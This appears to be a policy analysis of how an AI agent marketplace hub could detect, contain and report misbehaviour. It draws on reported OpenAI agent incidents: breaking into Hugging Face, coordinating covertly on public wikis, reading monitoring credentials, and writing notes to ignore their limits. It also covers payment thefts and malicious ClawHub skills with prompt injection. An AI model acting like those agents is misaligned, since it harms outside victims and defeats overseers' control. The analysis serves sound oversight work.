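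Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until a week afterward. The two companies then solved the case by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account. The companies matched this evidence within a day. A hub could make such comparisons routine, but companies on an open network could do the same if they kept compatible logs.

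### The message board that anyone could read

Most of the known wiki activity was on DseWiki, a German programming site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The dates through July come from Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

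| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents' first posts on DseWiki | No one, as far as is known | Nothing |
| June 2 | What looked like spam | A moderator | Began deleting pages |
| June 16–22 | About 13,000 edits, then silence | The moderator and probably OpenAI | The moderator kept deleting; OpenAI apparently shut the agents down |
| July 1–2 | A last burst of edits | Not known | Not known |
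| Late August | Traces of the earlier activity | Independent researchers | Investigated and published on September 4 |
| September 4 | The researchers' report and a Reuters story | The public | OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day |

The German wiki's moderator noticed the agents' posts nine days after they began but took them for spam, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August. Deleting pages did little to stop the agents. Business Today (2026) reports that for several days in June the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The clean-up took tens of hours and continued for five weeks after June 22.

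The agents were not hiding their origin. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher," but anyone can choose such a name on a wiki. Some of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* therefore gives strong circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but confirmation had to come from OpenAI.

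They also found that the posts stopped soon after sources tied to OpenAI visited the wiki, and inferred that employees had discovered the activity and ended it. If this inference is right, some people at OpenAI knew that agents were using an unauthorized message board several days before their colleagues let the hacking test continue on June 27. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately say what it had known or why it had waited.

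One advantage of the wiki over OpenAI's logs was that outsiders could investigate it without permission. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the public edit history and published their data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours, German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was using his own AI agent to search elsewhere for the same names and phrases, and was sharing new sites.

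### Which lessons apply to a hub

Neither setting was a transaction hub. OpenAI's research environment was easier to oversee in some ways, because one company owned every agent, could read its reasoning and could switch it off. But a hub's agents would not usually be practicing hacking with safeguards off. A hub would also have customers who would complain if their goods never arrived, while no one inside OpenAI's environment had a similar reason to complain.

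The wiki is also an imperfect guide to trade on the open web, because it had no payments or contracts. It also let strangers post without proving who they were, but a supplier can demand a verified agent ID.

Still, the two cases suggest that a hub would help identify who is responsible for misbehavior. The moderator saw at once that the posts were unwelcome but could not find out who was behind them. A hub that ties every agent to an owner would have given the moderator someone to contact. It would not have improved the decision on June 27, because OpenAI's staff could already trace the activity but misjudged how serious it was.

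An operator also has to protect its monitoring. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If the agents had tampered with the tool, investigators could not have trusted its record.

We can't estimate a detection rate from two incidents at one company, especially since we know of them only because they became public. They do show that people can remain unaware of activity that takes place in public. Hugging Face announced its break-in five days after it began, whereas 94 days passed between the moderator's first deletions and the researchers' report.

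### Why an operator might not look or tell

Stopping a test costs the operator money immediately, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on someone else. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and would prevent a break-in that does $10 million in damage. If the operator had to pay for all the damage, it would gain by pausing whenever an alert meant more than a 0.2 percent chance of a break-in. If it expected to pay only a tenth, the threshold would rise to 2 percent, and it would ignore an alert that meant a 1 percent chance, even though pausing would be better overall.

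OpenAI has since changed its default, so that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts from its new monitoring unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A hub could adopt the same rule, but an unnecessary pause would interrupt business for firms that had done nothing wrong. Making the hub's operator pay part of any loss would also give it more reason to look for misbehavior, as Britain's refund rules do for banks.

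A hub operator also has a reason to hide fraud, because reporting it may drive participants to a rival that finds less fraud or doesn't report it. The operator can tell participants about fraud against them while hiding how common it is. Outside reviewers may not solve this if they depend on the operator for access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR see only what OpenAI allows and have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

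OpenAI says it handled the two incidents differently because they were different kinds of event. According to the company's full statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, so it contacted the victim and told the public the next day. It considered the wiki posts an example of misalignment, or unintended model behavior, similar to examples it had already published. It also says the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

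The distinction is partly reasonable, because a company whose passwords have leaked needs to know immediately, whereas odd behavior in training may interest only researchers. But the wiki posts affected outsiders too. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*) that OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI did not need an industry standard to do so.

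In a less favorable account quoted by Willison, Reuters reports that OpenAI officials learned of the wiki incident weeks before it became public and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people told Reuters that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was on public websites. But outsiders took about three months to recognize that evidence, so a company might reasonably have expected the incident to go unnoticed if it said nothing.

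### Compulsory reports in payments and voluntary ones in AI

Payment companies in the EU have much less choice about reporting. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank or payment firm must tell its regulator about an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one within a month after that. The firm must also tell customers if the incident affects their financial interests. European regulators publish yearly totals without naming the firms.

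Payment firms also have to report fraud in common categories, and Europe's payment fraud figures come from these reports. No comparable figures exist for misbehavior by AI agents.

The EU's AI Act now also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The reports go to regulators, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the code of practice OpenAI signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment.

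The wiki posts don't fit either category well. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), but Nolan reports that the Commission would not say when it arrived, so it may have come before or after the press found out. The Commission said that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems," according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

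It is also unclear which models the rules cover. An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* questions whether Europe's reporting rules cover it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office demanded more information from both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

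According to Nolan, OpenAI had no legal duty in the United States to disclose either incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

OpenAI published a disclosure framework on September 17, along with six incident reports. The reports contain details that a regulator's statistics would leave out, such as notes a model wrote for its own later use, with instructions to ignore its usual limits. But the framework is voluntary, and the incidents are hard to count or compare. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a figure of 27 for one kind of behavior but said only that others had happened "many" or multiple times. One of them dated back to October 2025, almost a year before the disclosure.

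Compulsory reporting would make it harder for a hub to hide what it knows, but a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident has no effect if staff misjudge the alert. It could also discourage a company from looking closely. To address this, auditors could recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts. Suppose a hub dismisses 10,000 alerts in a month, and auditors find that four out of a sample of 200 were genuine. Staff probably dismissed about 200 genuine alerts. If they correctly identified another 300, they recognized about 60 percent of the misbehavior their monitors flagged. The audit would catch decisions like the one on June 27, but it would not count misbehavior that set off no alert.

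### Finding stray agents from public traces

Another way to depend less on operators is to look for the traces that agents leave in public. In June, before either incident became public, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposed an international monitoring body, independent of AI companies, to look for these traces. The researchers interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of trace by how easily monitors could collect them and how much they would reveal.

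The wiki incident is a useful test of those ratings. Bollinger and colleagues gave the top rating to conversations that users share publicly, but no users took part in the wiki activity. They considered traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable technical signal, but it probably would not have helped either, because OpenAI was running its own models and such traffic is visible mainly to cloud companies.

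The agents were identifiable by their repeated phrases, similar usernames and common cloud provider. Bollinger and colleagues had given this kind of fingerprint only a medium rating. Satter and Seetharaman describe investigators searching other sites for text from DseWiki and for unusual research questions, such as questions about cancer rates in Iowa. The method worked because the agents shared tasks and reused wording. Agents with unrelated tasks, or with instructions to vary their language, would be harder to find.

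Bollinger and colleagues give inhumanly fast activity a low rating because it is easy to mimic. The moderator's experience supports this rating, since thousands of rapid edits looked like ordinary spam. Bollinger and colleagues also acknowledge that public traces cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. On DseWiki, researchers found the agents about two months after the main burst of posts ended. In commerce, searches of public traces would also miss most private deals.

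Nobody knows what share of the agents' sites the searchers have found. By September 9, one investigator had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and another group had counted 23. Comparing separate searches could give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one team finds 20 sites and another finds 18, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 60 percent of the first team's sites. If it has also found 60 percent of all sites, there are about 30 in total, and the two teams together have found 26. This method works only if the searches are independent. The real investigators often started from the same phrases, which would make their lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

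Public incident registers could help people keep track of misbehavior, but they need careful editing. The OECD's register has two AI-generated entries on the 2026 wiki incident, and both give the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it began in 2023. Anyone using these entries to count incidents by year would count this one twice and miss it in 2026.

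False attribution may become a bigger problem now that the agents' usernames and phrases are public, because a prankster or competitor could copy them to make new posts look like OpenAI's. Axios reports that volunteers still could not link most of the newly found sites to any company. Developers could settle many of these cases by checking their logs when an investigator or site owner sends them a suspicious post, and a reporting law could require them to answer.

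## Can a hub stop the harm once it is noticed?

OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests after the July 19 alert about its hacking agents. Once a hub's operator notices misbehavior, it can usually stop the agent from doing anything more inside the hub. Undoing what the agent has already done is much harder, because the money, goods or data may be with someone the operator does not control.

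### Six ways to intervene

An operator has roughly six measures available, listed here from the mildest to the most severe. The times are estimates for an automated hub.

| Measure | How fast it works | Cost to innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a message | Before the message arrives | A good order fails |
| Delay a message | Before the message arrives | A good order waits, for seconds or days |
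| Limit an agent's rate | Seconds | A busy, honest agent falls behind |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | Seconds inside the hub, longer elsewhere | The agent's owner loses the service |
| Recall a payment | Minutes to weeks | An honest seller may lose money after shipping |
| Halt the venue | Seconds to start, possibly weeks to reverse | Everyone loses access |

Refusing a bad order prevents the harm entirely, but in the earlier example of a hub with a million purchases a day, refusing every suspicious order would block 9,990 good purchases along with 900 bad ones. If the operator held those orders for review instead, most innocent buyers would only face a delay. At two minutes per order, though, the reviews would take about 363 hours of staff time each day.

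Delays can also help when no single order is suspicious. Suppose one insurer cuts its price and thousands of shopping agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest company. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which would slow such cycles and give people time to respond. But every customer would have to wait, including those whose agents were doing nothing unusual.

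A rate limit caps how fast losses can grow. An agent that can place only ten $500 orders an hour can waste at most $5,000 an hour. But a limit on only the number of orders would not stop a single fraudulent order for $50,000.

Revoking credentials is a stronger step, and operators may have to take it before they know what is wrong. *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning* (Smith, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, the two cryptocurrency exchanges removed the access keys that connected customers' accounts to SignalPlus, a trading tool. Binance's founder had warned of a possible security problem, but its cause and extent were still unconfirmed. Acting early may have prevented thefts if the warning was right, but if it was wrong, customers needlessly lost a tool they relied on. A hub deciding whether to cut off a popular shopping agent would face the same choice,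 with many more people affected.

### Calling a payment back

Once a payment has gone through, the operator needs help from whoever holds the money. SWIFT gives each cross-border payment a unique reference, which lets banks follow it from one bank to the next. A bank that discovers a fraud can use the reference to send a stop request, and SWIFT's tracking service directs the request to the bank that has the payment. That bank can hold the money if it has not yet passed it on.

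There is little time to stop these payments, since most reach the receiving bank within an hour. That bank may take longer to credit the customer, which leaves some extra time. Once it has credited the money, it generally needs the customer's consent or a legal reason to take it back. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, which predates this service, the bank recovered the payment that other banks questioned on the way but not most of the money that reached its destination. SWIFT does not appear to publish a recovery rate for the service, so the evidence that it can find a payment quickly is stronger than the evidence that victims get their money back.

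Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, is a harder test because payments arrive within seconds. The central bank runs Pix and sets its rules, so Pix is quite similar to a hub. In November 2021 the central bank introduced a refund mechanism for fraud. A victim has 80 days to report the payment to their bank, which notifies the bank that received it. The receiving bank freezes whatever remains in the account, and the two banks have up to seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent. If they agree that it was, the victim gets the frozen money.

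Published figures have generally put the share of contested money returned below 10 percent, mainly because the original mechanism reached only the first account that received the money, and thieves quickly moved it to others. A redesigned version, which became mandatory for banks in February 2026, follows the money into later accounts. Comparing recovery rates before and after the change would be a good test of how much a wider view helps contain the harm, provided victims did not also start reporting fraud faster.

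The sooner a theft is reported, the more money a freeze can save. If thieves move half of the remaining money out of reach every ten minutes, a freeze after 20 minutes would save a quarter of the stolen money, and a freeze after an hour would save less than 2 percent. A victim's agent could shorten the delay, for example by checking immediately that a seller has issued a valid shipping number. But a dishonest seller's agent could move the money on within seconds.

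Recovering money is also different from refunding a victim. Under Britain's refund rules, for example, banks compensate most scam victims even if they recover nothing from the thief. An agent hub could similarly set up an insurance fund to compensate honest participants, but the thief would still have the money.

### Following stolen money on open blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions maintained by many computers. On public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, anyone can see money move from one address to another, but not who controls the addresses. No operator can reverse a completed payment, so these networks are a useful test of whether visibility alone can contain a theft.

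In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed North Korea and said the thieves had converted some of the money to bitcoin and other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses. In April, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.6 percent of the money was still traceable, 27.6 percent had "gone dark" and 3.8 percent, about $56 million, was frozen. COIN360 reports that security firms believe the thieves laundered more than $1 billion.

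So investigators could watch most of the money for two months but could freeze very little of it. Tracing may still help later if a thief tries to exchange the money at a company that checks its customers.

The theft from Binance on October 29, 2026, was more than four times as large, but much more of the money was frozen. The thieves took about $6.36 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency. TRM says others froze nearly $2.7 billion and the thieves still held $2.4 billion in currencies that no company can freeze. The remaining $1.3 billion or so falls into neither group.

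Later estimates of the frozen amount are slightly higher. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites an estimate of $2.85 billion from Elliptic, another tracing firm. Elliptic also found that the thieves had put $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine many people's payments to make them harder to trace.

On November 23 the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) said the US government had helped with "the freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of more than $2.9 billion. That is about 46 percent of the stolen money, but it counts frozen, seized and returned money together. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that a company can freeze money, a court can then restrain it, and prosecutors can then claim the same money, without the victim receiving any of it.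 The $1.17 billion the government is now trying to claim in court had already been frozen, so it does not add to the total.

Binance told CBS News the day after the theft that it had begun recovering assets, but neither the company nor the government has said how much has come back. Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to use an emergency fund and its own money to cover all losses, so customers did not have to wait for the recovery.

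Binance also had to do more than suspend deposits and withdrawals to stop the thieves. They had used an Ethereum feature that lets an account give a program permission to act for it, and Bureaucracy Times explains that these permissions could keep working after the suspension, until Binance revoked them. An agent hub could have the same problem if it suspends an agent but leaves a signed payment mandate valid with a card network, because someone may still be able to use the mandate.

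The suspension also cut off innocent customers' access. A week after the theft, Binance was still aiming to restore withdrawals of six currencies on November 13, which would be 15 days after the theft, according to Smith (2026), in *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens*.

### Why some of the Binance money could be frozen

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from what the thieves took. The Binance money included large amounts of stablecoins, which are digital tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary currency, usually dollars. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address from moving their tokens, but bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can do this.

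Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). TRM's Ari Redbord said the two companies had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour (EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026)). If he is right, they had by then frozen more than four-fifths of the total that the Justice Department reported 25 days later.

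TRM also credits part of the freezing to the Arbitrum Security Council, a small elected group with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a payment network built on Ethereum. The council has these powers even though people don't need its permission to use Arbitrum.

Supporters of hubs can fairly say that money stopped moving only where someone had the power to stop it. But Tether and Circle could block tokens afterward without approving every user in advance or making them trade in one marketplace. Their example supports central control over means of payment more than it supports confining agents to a hub. Such control could apply directly to agents on the open web, since those that pay through the x402 protocol usually use stablecoins.

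Thieves can exchange stablecoins for something else before the issuer freezes them. By November 7, Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the Binance money into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, which stablecoin issuers could not freeze (EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026)). Future thieves may make the exchange sooner, though they would probably get a poor price if they sold hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens within minutes. An issuer can also freeze the wrong address, in which case a seller who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens for goods could lose both the goods and the payment.

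A freeze also does not return the money. Bureaucracy Times reports that Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if the US government wins its claim. An operator that can replace tokens can come close to reversing a theft, but in this case the replacement depends on a court case. Legal costs could easily exceed the value of a disputed $6,000 purchase.

### A spending limit that changed too late

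Preventing a bad deal from becoming final is usually easier than reversing it. Reid and colleagues, for example, describe a server purchase in which a manager cut the agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during talks that lasted several days. The agent had checked the limit only at the start and agreed to a price above the new one.

Suppose the price is $16,000. The seller has a valid order and may already have set aside the servers or hired a subcontractor. The buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process and argue that its agent lacked authority. The seller can reply that it had no way of knowing this.

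A final authority check would have stopped the deal. Just before committing, the agent would have looked up its current limit in the company's system, found it was $10,000, and refused the order. The check might take less than a second, and the seller would have lost only the time it spent negotiating.

The hub could require this check instead of trusting the agent to make it, which would help if someone had hijacked the agent. But the hub would need the current limit. If the company had changed the limit only in its own system, the hub could compare the order with an old $20,000 mandate and let it pass. To prevent this, the hub would have to query the company's system directly or require a newly signed mandate for each large purchase.

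With a clearance period, the agents would agree on the $16,000 price, but the deal would become final only after, say, 24 hours. The hub would notify the manager, who could notice the mistake and cancel before the seller shipped anything. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before they commit. The manager would then have something short to review, and software could spot a disagreement about the terms.

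The clearance period depends on someone reading the notice, so it is less reliable than the authority check for this mistake. But it can catch mistakes that the check would miss. If the manager had changed the limit an hour after the agents made the deal, the check would have found nothing wrong, but the manager would still have had 23 hours to cancel. The check would also miss an order for the wrong servers if the agent stayed within its budget, but the manager could still cancel it during the clearance period.

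Waiting also has a drawback for sellers. Chan and colleagues note that merchants may have trouble predicting demand if customers can undo orders. A buyer's agent could reserve servers from five suppliers, keep looking for a better price and cancel four of the orders. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it would also penalize companies correcting an honest mistake.

Whether a clearance period is worth its cost depends on how common and expensive mistakes are. Suppose holding the servers for a day costs the seller $20, one deal in 1,000 is a mistake that would cost $6,000, and buyers catch half of these mistakes in time. The clearance period then prevents an average of $3 in losses per deal, much less than the $20 it costs. If one deal in 100 is a mistake, it prevents $30 in losses per deal, which is more than it costs. A hub could therefore clear routine orders immediately and hold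 only unusually large ones, or those from a supplier the buyer has never used.

### Harm that no one can recall

A clearance period works for servers because the seller can wait to ship them, but it doesn't work for information, which the recipient has as soon as it arrives. If the dental clinic's agent sends patient records to a supplier by mistake, the hub can revoke the agent's credentials within seconds, but the supplier will still have the records. Even if the supplier agrees to delete them or a court orders it to, the clinic can't be sure that no copies remain.

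The clinic can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a patient's medical history. Hugging Face replaced some of the credentials that OpenAI's agents took.

For that kind of data, the operator has to act before the message leaves. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which the agent never sees the real information. It writes messages with placeholders for details such as a customer's name or date of birth, and separate software fills in only the details that the recipient is allowed to have. A hijacked agent could send out the placeholders, but they would mean nothing without the software that holds the real values. The method is less useful when the agent needs the details to do its job, for example when it has to compare patients' symptoms.

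An attacker's instructions are hard to withdraw because agents can copy them. Chan and colleagues suggest that whoever runs a communication channel could take down a malicious message that is spreading between agents. That would protect agents that have not yet read the message, but others may already have saved the instructions in their memory or sent them elsewhere.

If one hijacked agent passed its instructions to two new agents every minute, and each of them did the same, there would be 243 hijacked agents after five minutes and more than 59,000 after ten. Real growth would slow as the attack ran out of vulnerable agents, but a person who took ten minutes to read an alert could still be far too late. A hub could respond faster by automatically blocking copies of the instructions, although an agent might get past the block by rewording them.

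An operator could find the affected agents with taint tracing, which Reid and colleagues recommend. The hub labels each piece of text with its origin and keeps the label attached as agents pass the text along. When the hub discovers a malicious message, it can look up which agents received material from that message and suspend only those agents. The labels stop being useful when an agent takes the text outside the hub, unless other systems preserve them.

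The operator would also need to keep old versions of every message. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that Moltbook, a social platform for agents, let people edit existing posts without proving who they were. An attacker could have added instructions to a post that someone had already checked, then removed them after agents had read it. Without a copy of the version containing the instructions, an investigator would see only a harmless post.

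Physical harm cannot be rolled back either. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that injures someone while controlling a robot, and suggest compensation where reversal is impossible. An ordinary purchase can also lead to physical harm. If the clinic's agent buys a counterfeit sterilizer that does not kill bacteria, the hub may be able to return the $5,800 and expel the seller, but it cannot undo the infections of patients already treated with the contaminated instruments.

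## What happens when the hub itself fails or is misused?

An operator can refuse orders and revoke credentials only while its hub is working and under its control. If thieves get in or the hub breaks down, every participant is affected at once. A government or company with power over the hub could also use it for purposes unrelated to catching misbehavior. All of this has happened with payment systems, and similar trouble began at venues for AI agents in 2026.

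### The break-ins at C&M Software and Sinqia

Many Brazilian banks connect to the instant payment system Pix through a technology company. Similar companies would probably appear around an agent hub, because a dental clinic is unlikely to build its own connection.

C&M Software is one such company. Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025), a security firm, reports that criminals paid a C&M employee about $3,000 to share his login and enter commands that let them into its systems. There they seem to have found the keys that C&M's customers used to sign payments. At 2:03 a.m. on June 30, 2025, they began taking money from an account that the financial company BMP Money Plus held at the central bank. Within about five hours, they made 166 Pix transfers worth R$541 million ($97 million).

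BMP learned of the theft at about 4 a.m., when someone at another bank called about an R$18 million transfer. The last fraudulent transfer went out at 7:04. If the thieves took the money at a steady rate, about three-fifths of it left after the call. Two other institutions told police they had lost a combined R$153 million. Estimates of the total loss vary widely. BMP said it had recovered about $29 million by July 3.

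Pix did not flag the theft. Its settlement system leaves fraud checks to the institution that sends the money, and the thieves' orders looked legitimate enough to set off no alerts, according to LACNIC, Latin America's internet address registry. As in the Bangladesh Bank theft, businesses further along the payment route became suspicious. The head of two cryptocurrency platforms says they noticed unusual buying at 12:18 a.m., more than three hours before BMP knew anything was wrong.

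A signature identifies the sender only if nobody else can use the key. An agent hub could require participants to sign orders on their own devices, so that a connecting company could forward orders but not create them. Small businesses would then have to manage their own keys, which is one of the jobs they would want to outsource.

The central bank cut C&M off on the day of the theft. That prevented more thefts through C&M but also interrupted Pix at almost 300 institutions, although press reports counted six or eight victims. C&M partly resumed service on July 3, but at first it could carry Pix transfers only on weekdays between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. The central bank also suspended seven payment firms that it suspected of receiving stolen money.

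Two months later, on August 29, attackers used IT suppliers' stolen logins to get into Sinqia, which connected 24 institutions to Pix, according to BeyondMachines. Sinqia's parent company told US regulators that the unauthorized transactions totaled about R$710 million ($130 million) and affected two institutions. CyberInsider reports that Sinqia detected the attack the same day and stopped processing payments, and that the central bank then disconnected it. The parent company said it had recovered part of the money but did not say how much (ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Fintech Firm to Attempt $130 Million Theft via Pix*).

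On September 5 the central bank set a cap of R$15,000, or about $2,770, on transfers by certain institutions that connect through technology companies. Ayres reports in *Brazil's central bank enhances security of the financial system* that the bank's governor said 99 percent of corporate transfers were already below that amount. Under such a cap, thieves would need about 36,000 transfers to steal what they took from BMP in 166 transfers, and a burst of that size is much easier to notice. According to the law firm Demarest, the Pix cap can be lifted if the central bank accredits the technology company and the institution supplies an assurance report.

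An agent hub could put a similar cap on orders that arrive through a new connecting company. But a $2,770 cap would block the clinic's $6,000 sterilizer, so the hub would need a slower route for larger orders.

### The day T2 stopped

Banks in the euro area settle large payments with one another through a system called T2, which handled an average of €1.9 trillion a day in 2025. It broke down on February 27 of that year. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* explains that a piece of storage hardware and its backup failed at the same time, which the manufacturer considered unprecedented. Staff first suspected the database, so they ran precautionary checks before switching to a second site. T2 was unavailable for about ten hours, and a linked system for settling securities trades for about eight. Some people got their salaries and pensions late.

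The system failed even though, according to an ECB official who spoke to Reuters in a report carried by TimesLIVE (2025), the ECB had recently overhauled it after a string of outages in 2020. Repairs can also cause failures. A software update led to two shorter outages, on June 29 and July 6, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. T2 still met its target for 2025, with technical availability of 99.8 percent, because one very bad day has little effect on an annual average.

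When T2 stopped, most payments waited, but agents might not wait. If the clinic's agent has to buy a sterilizer by Friday and the hub is down, it may go to a seller's website, where no operator is watching. An outage could therefore move trades outside the hub while its monitoring is down. The clinic could forbid its agent to trade elsewhere, but then an outage would halt its purchasing.

Most failures are much smaller than T2's. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). About 58 percent affected fewer than 1,000 transactions or none, and only 30 incidents affected more than a million. But 29 percent of all the incidents began with a failure at another company the firm relied on. Each affected firm files its own report, so one fault at a shared supplier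 can produce dozens of reports. These figures suggest that a hub's typical year would be uneventful and that most of the expected damage would come from a few large failures, which are hard to predict from past averages.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A shared venue can also spread harm while working normally. Users of the open-source agent OpenClaw can add abilities to it by installing "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code, from a public registry called ClawHub. The registry's operator can screen and remove what people publish, though ClawHub is not a transaction hub.

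In early 2026 attackers uploaded skills to ClawHub that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5 investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave them names like those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. One of the fake skills reached ClawHub's front page, according to Fortune (2026).

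The malicious share of the registry is less certain. *ASTELD* (2026) cites one audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (about 12 percent) and a later scan that found at least 824 among more than 10,700 (about 8 percent). *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 20 percent. The registry was growing quickly, so the auditors probably examined different sets of skills.

Better admission checks would have made this campaign harder. Anyone with a short file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill. If ClawHub had verified publishers' identities and limited each new one to ten skills, the attackers would have needed 119 identities instead of twelve accounts. They might have bought or stolen some, but that would have been more expensive and more likely to leave evidence.

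Checking the skills is harder. *ASTELD* points out that a malicious skill can consist of ordinary sentences that tell the agent to do something harmful, which software designed to find malicious code will miss. Scanners that look for such instructions flag a large share of skills. One reported at least a low-risk finding for 91.4 percent of skills and another for 55.2 percent, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). Many of these findings may be accurate, since a skill that reads files does carry some risk, but a registry that rejected every skill with a finding would lose most of its skills.

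Combining scanners does not settle which listings to reject, because the scanners rarely flag the same ones. *After the Party* (2026) examined 61,990 listings that three scanners had checked. At least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. ClawHub could reject 39 percent of these listings or 0.7 percent, depending on whether it required one flag or all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found a similar pattern. It argues that the disagreement is useful because the scanners look for different things, and that people should review the disputed cases. With tens of thousands of disputed listings, that would take a great deal of work.

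Some attacks get past admission checks because they start with something people already trust. In early 2026, attackers poisoned Axios, a code package that many programs use, and the damage reached OpenClaw users, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). A registry could have verified every skill's publisher and still passed on the poisoned code. To catch this, the registry would have to keep checking the outside code that approved skills depend on.

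Security can also fail at the services that run tools for agents. In 2025 the security company GitGuardian found that one such service, Smithery, had a flaw that exposed a credential with control over more than 3,000 hosted tools. Smithery fixed the flaw, and GitGuardian found no sign that criminals had used it. Vetting the makers of those tools would not have prevented the flaw, because the mistake was Smithery's.

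### What spread on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for agents, the harmful material was in the posts. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) found 506 attempts to plant instructions in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments. If each attempt was a separate post or comment, about one in 45 contained an attack. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a larger study of 232,000 posts, found the platform mostly harmless but warned of rarer dangers such as leaked credentials.

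Zenity Labs tested how agents respond to such material by publishing posts with links to a site it controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 different agent connections had visited the site, according to The Decoder. Crude commands did not work in the tests, but posts that told a story did. The site only recorded visits, so the experiment shows that agents would follow a stranger's link but doesn't show whether they would have gone on to send money or data.

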